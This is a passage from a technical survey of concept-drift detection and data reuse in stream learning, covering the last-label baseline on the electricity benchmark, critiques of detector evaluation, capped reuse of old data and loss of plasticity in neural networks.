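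Gama and colleagues were among the first to use these data to test a detector. They trained a decision tree on the examples that DDM selected and tested it on the last day. Its error rate was 10.4%, compared with 18.7% for a tree trained on all the data and 12.5% for one trained on the last year. No other starting point for the training data gave a lower error. However, a day has only 48 half-hours, so these rates correspond to five, nine and six mistakes. On the last week, a test set of 336 half-hours, the error rates were 19.9%, 23.5% and 24.7%, in the same order.

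By January 2013, researchers had used the data in more than 40 experiments on concept drift. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested a predictor that ignores the inputs and repeats the last label. It was right 85.3% of the time. The label is "down" 58% of the time, so if the labels were independent, the predictor would be right only about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²).

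The labels come in runs, since a price above its daily average usually stays there for hours. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) reports that "down" follows "down" with probability 0.87 and "up" follows "up" with probability 0.83. The average run therefore lasts between three and four hours. The last-label rule makes one mistake each time the label changes, which happens about seven times a day.

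For the drifting average, a window of one observation was best only under extremely fast drift, because the noise was independent across observations. In the electricity data, a short-lived departure from the usual price level lasts for several labels, and the last label is the best indicator of whether it is continuing.

Žliobaitė ran a range of adaptive classifiers in MOA, a widely used software package for learning from streams, and only two beat the last-label rule. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows kappa plus, a measure Bifet and colleagues proposed, which is the share of the last-label rule's mistakes that a classifier avoids. It is 1 for a perfect classifier, 0 for one that matches the rule's accuracy, and negative for one that does worse.

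| Method | Accuracy (%) | Kappa plus |
|---|---|---|
| Leveraging bagging (many trees) | 88.6 | 0.22 |
| Adaptive option tree | 86.7 | 0.10 |
| **Repeat the last label** | 85.3 | 0 |
| Bagging with ADWIN | 84.5 | −0.05 |
| Hoeffding adaptive tree | 83.6 | −0.12 |
| Single classifier with DDM | 82.7 | −0.18 |
| Naive Bayes, no adaptation | 74.2 | −0.76 |
| Always "down" | 57.5 | −1.89 |

Nearly all of these classifiers look good compared with always answering "down". Bifet and colleagues also surveyed 16 published accuracies on the same data, and only six were higher than 85.3%.

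The problem continued after 2013. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports that a new model's error rate on the electricity data settled at about 14.6%, without the sudden jumps that DDM's inventors had seen. The paper suggests that the model's ability to adapt may explain the smooth curve. But repeating the last label has almost the same error rate, 14.7%.

### Alarms at random

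A classifier may beat another on these data because it restarts often, whether or not its detector works. Žliobaitė demonstrated this with a detector that ignores the data and raises an alarm after each item with a fixed probability. The predictor also ignores the inputs and predicts the most common label since the last alarm. Its accuracy rises with the frequency of alarms, from 58% with no alarms, when it always predicts "down", to 85% with an alarm after every item, when it predicts the last label. If the labels were independent, more frequent alarms would lower the accuracy from 58% to 51%.

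Label runs also make real detectors raise alarms too often, because tests such as DDM's treat mistakes as independent. For example, a predictor that always answers "down" makes its mistakes in the same runs as the "up" labels. By a rough calculation, this multiplies the variance of its average error rate over a long stretch by nearly six. A threshold of three standard deviations then corresponds to only about 1.3, which chance exceeds around one time in ten. The effect is probably weaker for a classifier that uses the inputs. These needless alarms raise the classifier's accuracy, which makes the detector look good.

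Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts*, repeated the experiment with real classifiers. They restarted a Hoeffding tree (a decision tree that grows as data arrive) at random times and looked for the best restart probability on six real streams. They also measured how much each label depends on the previous one, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

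| Stream | Dependence on the last label | Best restart probability per item | Accuracy at that probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.85 | 3% | 86.9 |
| Electricity | 0.70 | 1% | 83.2 |
| Poker hands | 0.38 | 4% | 78.5 |
| Nebraska weather | 0.26 | 0 | 73.4 |
| Airline delays | 0.15 | 0 | 65.1 |
| Parking lots | 1.00 | 0 | 86.2 |

On the first five streams, random restarts helped only where labels depended strongly on their predecessors. The parking data are an exception, because the tree trained on samples from the previous day and could not use the latest label. With naive Bayes instead of the tree, restarts also helped slightly on the weather data. Almeida and colleagues conclude that a detector should at least beat the best random restarts before anyone credits it with finding drift.

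Albert Bifet reached a similar conclusion in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). Raising an alarm at regular intervals, regardless of the data, improved the classifier's accuracy and beat some of the best real detectors on the electricity and forest cover data.

### When the last label is a fair competitor

Repeating the last label is a strong rule only on some data. Bifet and colleagues worked out when it beats always predicting the more common of two classes. The two rules differ only after an item of the rarer class, so repeating the last label is more accurate if the rarer class follows itself more than half the time. In their ozone data, 3% of days have high ozone, and the day after a high-ozone day is also high with probability 0.11. The last-label rule scores 94% there, compared with 97% for always predicting a normal day. For airline delays, where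 the probability is 0.53, the last-label rule scores 58% and the other rule 55%. In a set of network intrusion records, the last-label rule scores 99% because attacks come in long series.

They also proposed adding the most recent labels to a classifier's inputs. A decision tree can then learn, for instance, that the price will probably stay up unless it is late in the evening. On the electricity and forest cover data, this raised kappa plus above zero for classifiers that had scored below the last-label rule. However, the method needs labels to arrive promptly. If the true answer arrives a year later, as in credit scoring, the classifier has only old labels, which may no longer help much in predicting the next one.

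### Eleven streams, with and without detectors

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) compared detectors with much simpler methods on 11 streams in *The Window Dilemma*. They paired naive Bayes and Hoeffding trees with four detectors, including DDM and ADWIN, and restarted the classifier at every alarm. They also tried restarts at fixed intervals, usually every 60 items. The strongest method they tested with built-in detectors was the adaptive random forest, which replaces individual trees that start to do badly.

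The baselines were ordinary random forests, which cannot detect drift and usually learn from a fixed data set. One forest trained only on the first 100 items. The other two were refitted every 50 items, one on the last 50 items and the other on all items so far. To save computing time, the interval was 500 items for the two insect streams and 5,000 for forest cover. The table shows accuracy in percent.

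| Stream | Last label | Tree with DDM | Tree with ADWIN | Tree, fixed restarts | Adaptive forest | Forest, never refitted | Forest, recent items | Forest, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 84.8 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 88.3 | 62.6 | 81.9 | 78.2 |
| Forest cover | 91.4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| Insects, abrupt | 25.0 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 40.0 | 71.4 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
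| Insects, incremental | 15.9 | 52.5 | 52.8 | 33.3 | 58.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| Keystrokes | 6.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 87.4 | 51.9 | 81.7 | 82.3 |
| Luxembourg | 48.0 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 64.0 | 94.8 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| MIRS | 49.8 | 63.7 | 63.8 | 63.0 | 76.5 | 69.7 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Weather | 68.1 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 72.6 | 78.1 | 72.8 | 72.1 | 79.1 |
| Ozone | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 91.6 | 92.6 |
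| Rialto | 0.0 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 53.9 | 72.8 | 14.2 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| Yoga | 48.7 | 54.6 | 54.8 | 52.5 | 68.8 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 79.0 |

The last-label rule has the highest score on forest cover, but it is always wrong on the Rialto stream. That stream has ten classes, and the same label practically never occurs twice in a row. On the keystroke data, which has four classes, the rule does far worse than random guessing. It succeeds on electricity and forest cover because of the order of the items in those two streams, so its success there is not evidence about drifting data in general.

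The forest that kept all past items beat the tree with DDM on nine of the 11 streams, losing only on electricity and forest cover, where the latest labels are very informative. It also beat the forest that used only recent items on eight streams, losing on electricity and the two insect streams, which were built to contain a real change. The old examples were therefore still useful on most streams. Some kind of retraining was also important, since the forest that stopped training after 100 items scored only 14.2% on Rialto and 19.3% on the incremental insect stream.

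These comparisons differ in classifier strength as well as drift detection, because a forest is a stronger classifier than a single tree. Gower-Winter and colleagues also conclude that the type of classifier often mattered more than whether it could detect drift. Among methods of similar strength, the evidence against detectors is weaker. The adaptive forest had the best median rank of all methods. The aggregated Mondrian forest, an online forest without detectors, was close behind. It was more accurate than the adaptive forest on five streams and less accurate on six.

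Adding the DDM detector to a single Hoeffding tree raised its accuracy by 4 to 14 points on electricity, forest cover, Rialto and both insect streams, and changed it by little more than a point on the other six. On the insect streams, the tree with DDM also beat the tree with fixed restarts by about 20 points. Restarting every 60 items leaves too little data to learn six kinds of insect, so knowing when to restart helped. On electricity, the two trees scored 86.1% and 86.0%.

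In a further experiment, Gower-Winter and colleagues let the two online forests update only as often as the refitted ones. The adaptive forest's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on electricity and from 89.4% to 69.7% on forest cover, so much of its advantage had come from seeing each label immediately. On every stream, the highest score now came from a refitted forest. The forest refitted on recent items scored highest on electricity and the insect streams, and the one refitted on all items scored highest on the other eight, so a user would still have had to know which to choose.

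Refitting on everything also takes a lot of computation. On Rialto, which has 82,250 items, refitting every 50 items means processing about 820 times as many examples as the stream contains. Stream learning developed partly to avoid this, and Gower-Winter and colleagues did not limit computing time equally for all methods. They also used default settings throughout, and some of the detectors might have done better with tuning.

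### Can anyone check an alarm?

Gower-Winter and colleagues go further and argue that detecting drift is an ill-posed problem. A detector has access only to a window of items, not to the distributions that produced them, and whether it detects a drift depends on how someone chose and divided that window. The paper illustrates this with a mean that climbs from 0 to 10 over 100 time steps. To compare the start with the end, a detector has to average over some stretch of each. Dividing the window in the middle gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, and dividing it after 90 steps gives about 4.5 and 9.5. The difference is about 5 in both cases, half of the real change, and moving the division makes one average more accurate and the other less.

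Gower-Winter and colleagues also argue that nobody can usually verify an alarm on a real stream, because nobody knows when the stream actually changed. Researchers therefore cite higher accuracy as evidence that a detector works. Gower-Winter and colleagues call this a fallacy, since random alarms can also raise accuracy. Even a correct alarm reveals little about what has changed or which old data are still valid. They do not consider detection pointless, but they want research to move from whether a stream has changed to where and how.

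The demonstration with the climbing mean is a weaker objection than the lack of verification, because a learner can predict well without identifying exactly when the change happened. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm also compares windows using only samples, but it has a guarantee on its prediction error.

Researchers can still judge a detector's alarms directly if they introduce the changes themselves. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) shuffled seven real data sets, including the electricity data, to remove any drift and any runs of the same label. They then introduced one change at a random point in the second half of each stream and counted an alarm as correct if it came within a fixed period after the change, such as 2,500 items for the larger sets. They repeated this 50 times for each setting, and tuned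 each detector on the other six data sets before testing it on the seventh.

The table shows F1 scores for sudden changes. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes the detector caught, and a perfect score is 1. The four changes were dropping all items with high values of one input, shuffling the inputs, making one class rarer, and relabeling one class as another.

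| Detector | Items dropped | Inputs shuffled | Class made rarer | Class relabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| ABCD, watching only the inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

SEED, which like ADWIN compares parts of a window, and STEPD, which compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy, had the best results overall. The detector that monitored only the inputs was almost perfect when the inputs were shuffled, but it could not detect a relabeled class, because the inputs stayed the same. GMA caught almost every change, but at least nine out of ten of its alarms were false. If it had been judged only by accuracy on a stream with label runs, it might have looked excellent because of its constant restarts.

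This answers the objection that nobody can check an alarm, though only for changes of these kinds. Even the best detectors raised many false alarms or missed many changes. Shuffling also removes the runs that cause trouble on real streams, as Cerqueira and colleagues acknowledge, so the benchmark does not measure how often a run would trigger a false alarm. Performance also depended on the classifier. When Cerqueira and colleagues relabeled a class in the electricity data, ADWIN scored 0.19 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.68 with a boosted combination of trees.

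Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, tested the link between accuracy and detection on artificial streams with known changes. The "detector" raised alarms at random, and each alarm led to a new classifier. Higher accuracy was associated with fewer missed changes but also with more false alarms, which agrees with the critics. The design contributed to this result, because the classifiers did not learn between alarms and new data could be used only when an alarm was raised. In two of the seven types of stream, the changes hardly affected accuracy, so accuracy could not be used to tell whether a detector had found them.

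### A blind classifier for image streams

The same problem arises in research on neural networks that learn continually from images. In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) studied two collections of photographs in upload order. CGLM contains about 460,000 pictures of 10,788 landmarks. CLOC contains 39 million pictures, and the task is to identify where each was taken, similar to the task Titsias and colleagues used to test their learned forgetting rate. The usual score is prequential accuracy, which is the accuracy on the next images in the stream.

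Hammoud and colleagues built a classifier that never looks at an image. It predicts the most common label among the last K images, and they chose the K that worked best. On CGLM, it was right 50% of the time with K = 1, while random guessing would be right about 0.01% of the time. On CLOC, it was right 17% of the time with K = 10. It probably does this well because people upload several pictures of the same place in a row.

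They then showed that a neural network can exploit these runs too. Their method, OverAdapt, takes a network already trained on a billion other images, freezes all but its last layer, and trains that layer only on the latest images. By the usual measure, accuracy on the next images, it scored 82% on CGLM, more than 30 points above the best published method they compared it with, and 27% on CLOC. But it had forgotten almost everything by the end, when it scored 5% and 1% on images from the whole stream. A network trained on random samples of all past images scored much lower on the next images, 34% and 14%, but much higher on images from the whole stream, 42% and 18%.

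To fix this, they score the network on images that come somewhat later in the stream, which they call near-future accuracy. They choose the smallest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, so that label runs no longer help but the images still come from nearly the same period. This gap is 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. With it, OverAdapt's score on CGLM fell by about 70 points, while the network that sampled from all past images kept roughly the same score and moved ahead. The best method in a further comparison, which had time for several updates per batch, scored 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. It also recognized 77% of the images from the whole CGLM stream. Methods that kept what they had learned thus tended to do well on new images.

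Scoring on later data is the right choice if labels will arrive late in practice, or if the aim is to test whether a network has learned to recognize what is in the images. It is less suitable for the electricity data, because the price of the last half-hour is public before the next one begins and is the most useful single piece of information a forecaster has. There it makes more sense to give every classifier the last label as an input and report how much it improves on the last-label rule. Neither remedy shows that a detector has found a real change. Testing that still requires knowing when the changes happened.

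## Regimes that come back and the reuse of old data

A learner that restarts at every change has to relearn each relation when it returns. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) use demand for cloud computing as an example in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*. A provider forecasts demand before it allocates servers, and demand jumps when a large group of workloads connects or disconnects. Two such groups, each either connected or not, give only four regimes, but demand may jump between them hundreds of times. The provider sees only total demand, so it has to infer when a jump has happened and whether it has seen the new level before.

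### Relearning and pooling

Gafni and colleagues reduce this to tracking a changing mean. The provider subtracts its usual forecast, which leaves a mean plus noise with standard deviation s. The mean takes one of M values and jumps S times in T steps. The learner is given s but not the values, their number or the times of the jumps. Its regret is the total absolute distance between its forecasts and the true means.

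The average of n observations misses the true mean by about s/√n. Over a stretch of L steps, these errors add up to

$$s\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2} + \dots + \frac{1}{\sqrt L}\right) \approx 2s\sqrt{L}$$

Suppose the learner knows when the mean jumps and starts a new average each time. Over S stretches of T/S steps, its regret is about S × 2s√(T/S) = 2s√(ST). If it also knows which regime is active, it can pool all the data from that regime. Each of the M regimes then has T/M observations, and the regret is about 2s√(MT).

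With s = 1, T = 10,000, S = 100 and M = 4, and ignoring the factor of 2, the total error is about 1,000 for relearning and about 200 for pooling. The ratio is √(S/M), so it grows without limit if the mean keeps jumping among the same few values.

### Blocks, compatibility tests and a cap

Gafni and colleagues' algorithm, Exposure-Capped Reuse, tries to come close to pooling without being told anything about the jumps. At each step it does the following:

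1. Like ADWIN, it looks for a split in the data since its last restart where the averages on the two sides differ by more than noise would explain. If it finds one, it stores the data so far as a block and starts a new one.
2. It compares the average of the current block with that of each stored block, and sets aside the stored blocks that differ by too many standard errors.
3. It also leaves out blocks that it has already used too much. Whenever a block contributes to a forecast based on W observations, its counter rises by 1/W. Once the counter reaches 4, the algorithm retires the block for good.
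4. It forecasts the average of the current block and all the stored blocks that remain.

Suppose the current block has 20 observations with an average of 2.8, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A stored block of 100 observations with an average of 3.1 differs by 0.3, or 1.2 standard errors, so the algorithm pools the two. A stored block of the same size with an average of 5.0 differs by 9 standard errors, so the algorithm does not use it.

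The method uses odd-numbered observations to choose where blocks begin and which ones match, and only even-numbered ones to compute the forecast. Otherwise, noise that made a block look compatible by chance would also enter the forecast. Forecasting from half the data raises the regret by a constant factor.

The cutoff in the proof is too loose for practical use. After 10,000 steps it is about 45 standard errors, so two blocks of 100 observations could differ by six times the standard deviation of the noise and still pass. In their main simulation, Gafni and colleagues lowered it to about 4 standard errors, a value they chose in separate trial runs.

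### Why more reuse can make forecasts worse

Stored blocks rarely contain data from only one regime. Because of the detection delay, the first observations after a jump end up in the old block. If the mean moves to another regime only briefly, the algorithm may miss the change altogether. Correcting the boundaries later does not fully solve this. Gafni and colleagues proved that even a learner that sees the whole series and knows both means can't always locate a jump exactly.

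Suppose a block contains 90 observations from a regime with mean 0 and 10 from a regime with mean 3, so its average is about 0.3. When the first regime returns, the block will probably pass the compatibility test. In a pool of 200 observations, it raises the forecast by 100 × 0.3/200 = 0.15. This error has the same sign every time, so it doesn't cancel out across blocks as noise tends to. Over 10,000 forecasts from a pool of that size, it would add 1,500 to the regret, more than the 800 that pooling saved in the first example.

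With the cap, the algorithm retires the block after 4 × 200 = 800 forecasts, when the block has added only 120. Retiring blocks does little harm if the regime keeps returning, because newer blocks replace them. A counter also rises more slowly as the pool grows. Since only half of the observations enter the pool, a counter reaches 4 once the pool has grown about sevenfold, and by then the old block has little influence.

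Gafni and colleagues proved that their algorithm needs the cap by constructing a stream in which impure blocks keep passing the test and most of the later, purer ones fail it. Without the cap, regret grows at least as fast as T^(5/8), up to logarithmic factors, compared with √T for pooling. That is a factor of T^(1/8), less than six for a million steps, so omitting the cap may do little harm on streams of ordinary length.

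### How often the mean can jump

Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the noise and the distances between regimes, the algorithm's regret is at most of order √(MT) + S√M. The first term, which is the regret of pooling, is at least as large as the second when the number of jumps S is at most √T, which is 100 jumps in 10,000 steps.

No algorithm can avoid a limit of this kind. If the closest regimes are a distance Δ apart, a learner needs about (s²/Δ²) ln(T/S) observations to notice a jump between them, and its forecasts are off by about Δ in the meantime. The regret is therefore at least of order

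$$\max\left\{\frac{s^2}{\Delta}\,S\ln\frac{T}{S},\;\; s\sqrt{MT}\right\}$$

The table shows these quantities without constants, for T = 10,000, M = 4, s = 1 and regimes at least 4 apart.

| Jumps S | Relearning, jump times known | Pooling, jump times and regimes known | Cost of noticing the jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 316 | 200 | 17 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 115 |
| 1,000 | 3,162 | 200 | 576 |

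With 1,000 jumps, old data could still be useful, but no learner can match the 200 that ideal pooling achieves. If the regimes are only 1 apart, detecting the jumps adds about 460 even when there are only 100 of them.

The value of reuse also depends on the loss. Under squared error, relearning adds about s² ln(T/S) to the loss for each stretch, because the errors s²/n add up to a logarithm. Gafni and colleagues give a rough argument that noticing a jump then adds about as much loss as relearning the mean after it. Old data can remove only the loss from relearning, so reuse reduces the total by at most a constant factor, however often the regimes return. In a simulation that moved from absolute to squared error in small steps, the benefit of reuse shrank steadily but did not disappear.

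### Tests on simulated and recorded data

In their main simulation, Gafni and colleagues used four means, −9, −3, 3 and 9, with noise of standard deviation 1. The horizon T ranged from about 4,000 to a million steps, and the number of stretches grew as √T/4. In theory, regret grows as T^0.75 for relearning and T^0.5 for pooling. The measured exponents were 0.725 for a learner that restarted at each alarm, 0.490 for ideal pooling and 0.540 for the new algorithm. Neighboring means were six standard deviations apart, which makes jumps easy to notice and regimes easy to tell apart.

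A second simulation varied the share of stored data that came from the wrong regime. With pure blocks, more reuse was always better. When 30% or 40% of the early data came from the wrong regime, a cap of 2 was the best of those tried. Compared with uncapped reuse, the standard cap of 4 raised regret by only 14 on pure data and lowered it by 241 when 40% of the early data were wrong.

They also replayed a recording of processor use on Amazon's cloud, which had three levels averaging about 3%, 34% and 99%. Reuse lowered the regret by 16.9%. With 24 stretches and three regimes, ideal pooling would reduce the estimation error by about 65%. The actual gain was probably smaller because jumps between such distant levels cause large errors before each alarm, which reuse cannot prevent.

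The other recording came from an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors, exposed to three concentrations of the flavoring diacetyl (0, 0.1 and 1 part per million). The table gives the mean absolute error in parts per million.

| Learner | Error |
|---|---|
| Capped reuse | 0.091 |
| Exponential forgetting | 0.112 |
| Restart at each alarm | 0.117 |
| CONDOR, which weights a pool of old models | 0.119 |

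The best exponential forgetting rate on the earlier days was 0.94, so the runner-up was nearly memoryless. Even the smallest error was almost as large as the gap between the two lowest concentrations.

In both tests on recorded data, Gafni and colleagues chose the order in which the regimes returned and how long each one lasted. The tests therefore show that the method handles real noise, but not how often real streams return to an earlier regime closely enough for old data to help.

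### Remembering which experts did well

When the learner combines a fixed list of experts, it can store their past weights instead of past data. Where fixed share passes weight to all experts alike, Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, give more to experts that have done well before. After the usual Bayesian update, the learner's next weights are

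$$v_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde v_t + \alpha \times (\text{a mixture of all earlier posteriors and the starting weights})$$

where ṽ<sub>t</sub> is the latest posterior. An expert that dominated 1,000 steps ago had a large weight then, so it keeps a noticeable share of the mixture. When it becomes the best expert again, its weight has less far to climb. In the simplest version, all the earlier posteriors count equally, and the learner needs to store only their running average.

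In one experiment, 20,000 experts forecast 1,400 random outcomes. At any time one expert was much better than the rest, with an average squared error of 0.0075 against 0.083. The best expert changed every 200 steps, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Fixed share lost about the same amount after every change, while mixing past posteriors lost less whenever an earlier expert returned. When ten experts took turns being the best over three rounds, mixing past posteriors did slightly worse than fixed share in the first round, when every expert was new, and better after that.

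Past posteriors also let the learner accumulate evidence over several short visits to a regime. In another test, also on artificial data, one expert was best for 200 steps and another for 50, in alternation. Fixed share never had time to switch to the second expert and did worse than a learner that ignored changes. With past posteriors, the second expert's weight started each visit a little higher, and after five visits it was high enough for the learner to switch.

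*Putting Bayes to sleep*, by Koolen, Adamskiy and Warmuth, shows that the method is ordinary Bayesian averaging over a special set of hypotheses, even though mixing in old posteriors that the learner has since updated looks odd from a Bayesian point of view. Each hypothesis pairs one expert with a schedule of when it is awake. While awake, it uses its expert's forecast. While asleep, it adopts the combined forecast of the awake hypotheses, so Bayes' rule leaves its weight unchanged. A hypothesis that sleeps through the periods when its expert would predict badly therefore loses no weight during them.

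Each change of expert appears in two timetables, since one expert falls asleep and another wakes up. The learner therefore incurs two losses for not knowing when the change happens. As a result, long-term memory improves the guarantee only if there are very many experts. In the experiment with 20,000 experts, fixed share incurs a loss of ln 20,000 = 9.9 nats at each change for not knowing the next expert. The corresponding figure in the bound of Koolen and colleagues is about 7.1 nats, most of it from the second timing loss. Their bound also includes about 28 nats for identifying the three good experts, so with only six changes the two guarantees are nearly equal.

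Training on the wrong data can also harm experts that learn. In *Freezing and Sleeping*, Koolen and van Erven (2010) distinguish experts that train on all the data from experts that train only on the segments where they are in use.

Listing experts becomes impractical when the choices are continuous, such as the d weights of a linear model. In *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*, Assos, Brahmbhatt and Hazan (2026) study the case where the best choice switches k times among m points. For losses such as squared prediction error, relearning after each switch gives a total regret of order dk, ignoring logarithmic factors. Treating a fine grid of choices as experts and mixing past posteriors lowers this to md + k, but the grid grows exponentially with d. With d = 100, k = 100 and m = 2, the regret falls from about 10,000 to about 300. Assos and colleagues proved that,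 if a conjecture about the difficulty of finding hidden patterns in random hypergraphs is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee much less than k√d, which is 1,000 here. If the loss is curved in every direction, as with the squared distance to a target point, relearning has a regret of only about k, and old data are hardly needed.

### Choosing which observations to condition on

Bayes with Adaptive Memory (BAM), which Nassar and colleagues propose in place of ordinary Bayesian updating, stores every past batch of data and doesn't need a list of experts. For each new batch, it looks for the set of old batches that, together with the original prior, gives the new data the highest probability. It then forms its posterior from those batches and the new one.

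Suppose a learner starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. It has stored two batches of 15 tosses, one with 12 heads and one with 3, and a new batch has 11 heads.

| Old batches used | Probability of 11 heads in 15 tosses |
|---|---|
| None | 0.063 |
| The one with 12 heads | 0.157 |
| The one with 3 heads | 0.002 |
| Both | 0.059 |

BAM would use the first batch and ignore the second, whereas ordinary Bayes would use both. If neither batch helped, BAM would return to its original prior. Because 21 stored batches can form more than two million possible sets, Nassar and colleagues use a quick approximate search. A small new batch can resemble old data by chance, so they also subtract a penalty that grows as the chosen batches move the prior further from the original.

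When the coin's bias moved up and down in a cycle, BAM followed it without the slight delay of a run-length learner. In a simulated control task, a program had to swing up a pole on a moving cart while gravity changed between a few values. BAM learned from scratch the first time it met a new value, like a learner that resets, but it regained good control much sooner when that value returned.

Nassar and colleagues also rotated images of handwritten digits by 32 random angles. With ten labeled examples from a new angle, BAM picked useful old sets of images and classified 71.8% of the images correctly, compared with 55% for the same kind of linear model trained on all the sets. The data did not arrive as a stream, so this test shows only that BAM can choose relevant data.

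BAM uses the new batch twice, first to choose old data and then to update the posterior, so a chance pattern in that batch can influence the estimate twice. Gafni and colleagues avoid this by splitting their observations. BAM also has no limit on how often it reuses a batch, and its memory grows with the stream. Conditions did not change within a batch in its experiments, so they did not test what happens when a stored batch mixes two regimes.

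### Retrieving similar examples

Du (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Online Learning for Concept Drift Adaptation*, gives a small neural network a fixed-size buffer of recent examples. For each new example, the network finds the stored ones closest to it in the network's internal representation and trains on them together with the new one. A more cautious version drops examples that are too old or too different and gives the rest less weight. The table shows prequential accuracy at the end of each stream, in percent, averaged over three runs.

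| Stream | No memory | Retrieval | Cautious retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 83.3 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| Electricity load | 68.6 | 73.9 | 72.6 |
| Airline delays | 71.2 | 71.0 | 71.2 |

All three scores on electricity prices are below the 85.3% scored by always predicting the previous label. The gain on electricity load is larger, but the accuracy without memory had a standard deviation of about four points across runs on that data.

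It is unclear whether returning regimes contributed to these gains. The buffer discards its oldest examples first, so it cannot help when a regime returns after a long absence. On electricity prices, removing the age limit from the cautious version left its accuracy unchanged. Retrieval also gives the network more examples to train on at every step, which could help by itself. Du did not compare retrieval with training on random examples from the buffer.

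Selecting old data by how similar its inputs are to the current ones is risky under concept drift, because the relation between inputs and outcomes may have changed. When a spam filter receives a message with the phrase "Facebook support", the most similar old messages might be legitimate ones from before spammers adopted the phrase. BAM and capped reuse compare old data with the latest outcomes, which can reveal such a change.

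### A separate memory for each part of a model

A change may affect only part of what a learner knows. When a corridor is blocked, a delivery robot must update what it knows about that corridor, but its data on the rest of the building remain valid. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) applies this idea to a learner that chooses actions to collect rewards. For each action in each state, the learner's model has an average reward and a set of probabilities for what happens next. The environment may change between periods, and the learner knows when a new period begins but not which entries in the model have changed.

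For each entry, the learner starts with data from the current period and adds earlier periods one at a time, going backward. After each addition it calculates a range of plausible values, and it stops when no single value lies within all the ranges so far. It can therefore use a long history for an entry that has not changed for a long time and a short one for an entry that changed recently. If a fraction ε of the entries changes between periods, an entry typically keeps its value for about 1/ε periods, and Maity and colleagues proved that storing that many periods is enough.

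The simulated environment had 50 states and four actions, so the model had 200 entries of each kind. When four entries of each kind changed between periods, separate memories reduced the loss over the last 40 periods by 28.2%, compared with one shared memory as short as the shortest of them. When only one entry of each kind changed, the reduction was 65.2%, because a shared memory then discards far more valid data. The loss of a learner that pooled its entire history rose over successive periods.

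This method reuses only an unbroken stretch of recent data. If the corridor reopens, the older data become correct again, but the data from the blocked period come after them. The backward search stops at the blocked period, so the robot has to relearn the corridor.

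## Neural networks that adapt by further training or from their context

A neural network can use past data through its weights and its context. The weights hold the results of earlier training, and further training changes them. The context is the input the network reads when it makes a prediction, which can include earlier observations and their answers. For example, a neural spam filter could train on every newly labeled message, or it could keep its weights fixed and read the last 100 labeled messages along with each new one.

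### Loss of plasticity

A learner with outdated beliefs, such as the Bayesian learner whose coin changed, recovers once it has seen enough new data. A neural network can have a more lasting problem called loss of plasticity, in which long training on changing data makes it worse at learning anything new, however much new data it gets. Catastrophic forgetting is a different problem that affects old tasks.

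Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They built a long sequence of tasks in which the network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. For each task, the network trained on 1,200 images, going through them 250 times, and then classified 200 new ones. The tasks were about equally hard, so lower accuracy on later tasks meant that the network had become worse at learning.

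The networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network (one with no hidden layers), and some did worse. The preprint of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), gives 89% for an early task and 77% for the 2,000th. The same decline occurred with many network designs and training settings.

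In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues first trained a network to recognize five kinds of object, then added five more at a time until there were 100. The network kept training on the old kinds too, and nothing it had learned became false, so outdated knowledge could not explain a decline in accuracy. With up to 40 kinds, it was more accurate than a network retrained from scratch at each stage, but with all 100, its accuracy was 5% lower. Retraining took no more computation here, because both networks went through all the available images 200 times at each stage. In practice, developers want to continue training an old network mainly to avoid such repeated passes over old data.

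The third example was a simulated four-legged robot that learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps. A standard training method did well until the first change and then got worse with each new one. When the friction stayed constant, performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every attempt. A robot that learns from its own movements gets different data whenever its way of walking changes, so its data drift even if its environment stays the same.

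Many units in these networks had become dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its input is below a threshold. If such a unit outputs zero for every input, gradient descent no longer changes its weights, so it stays inactive. Other units had become near copies of one another, and the weights of the failing robot's network had grown steadily.

### Resetting part of a network

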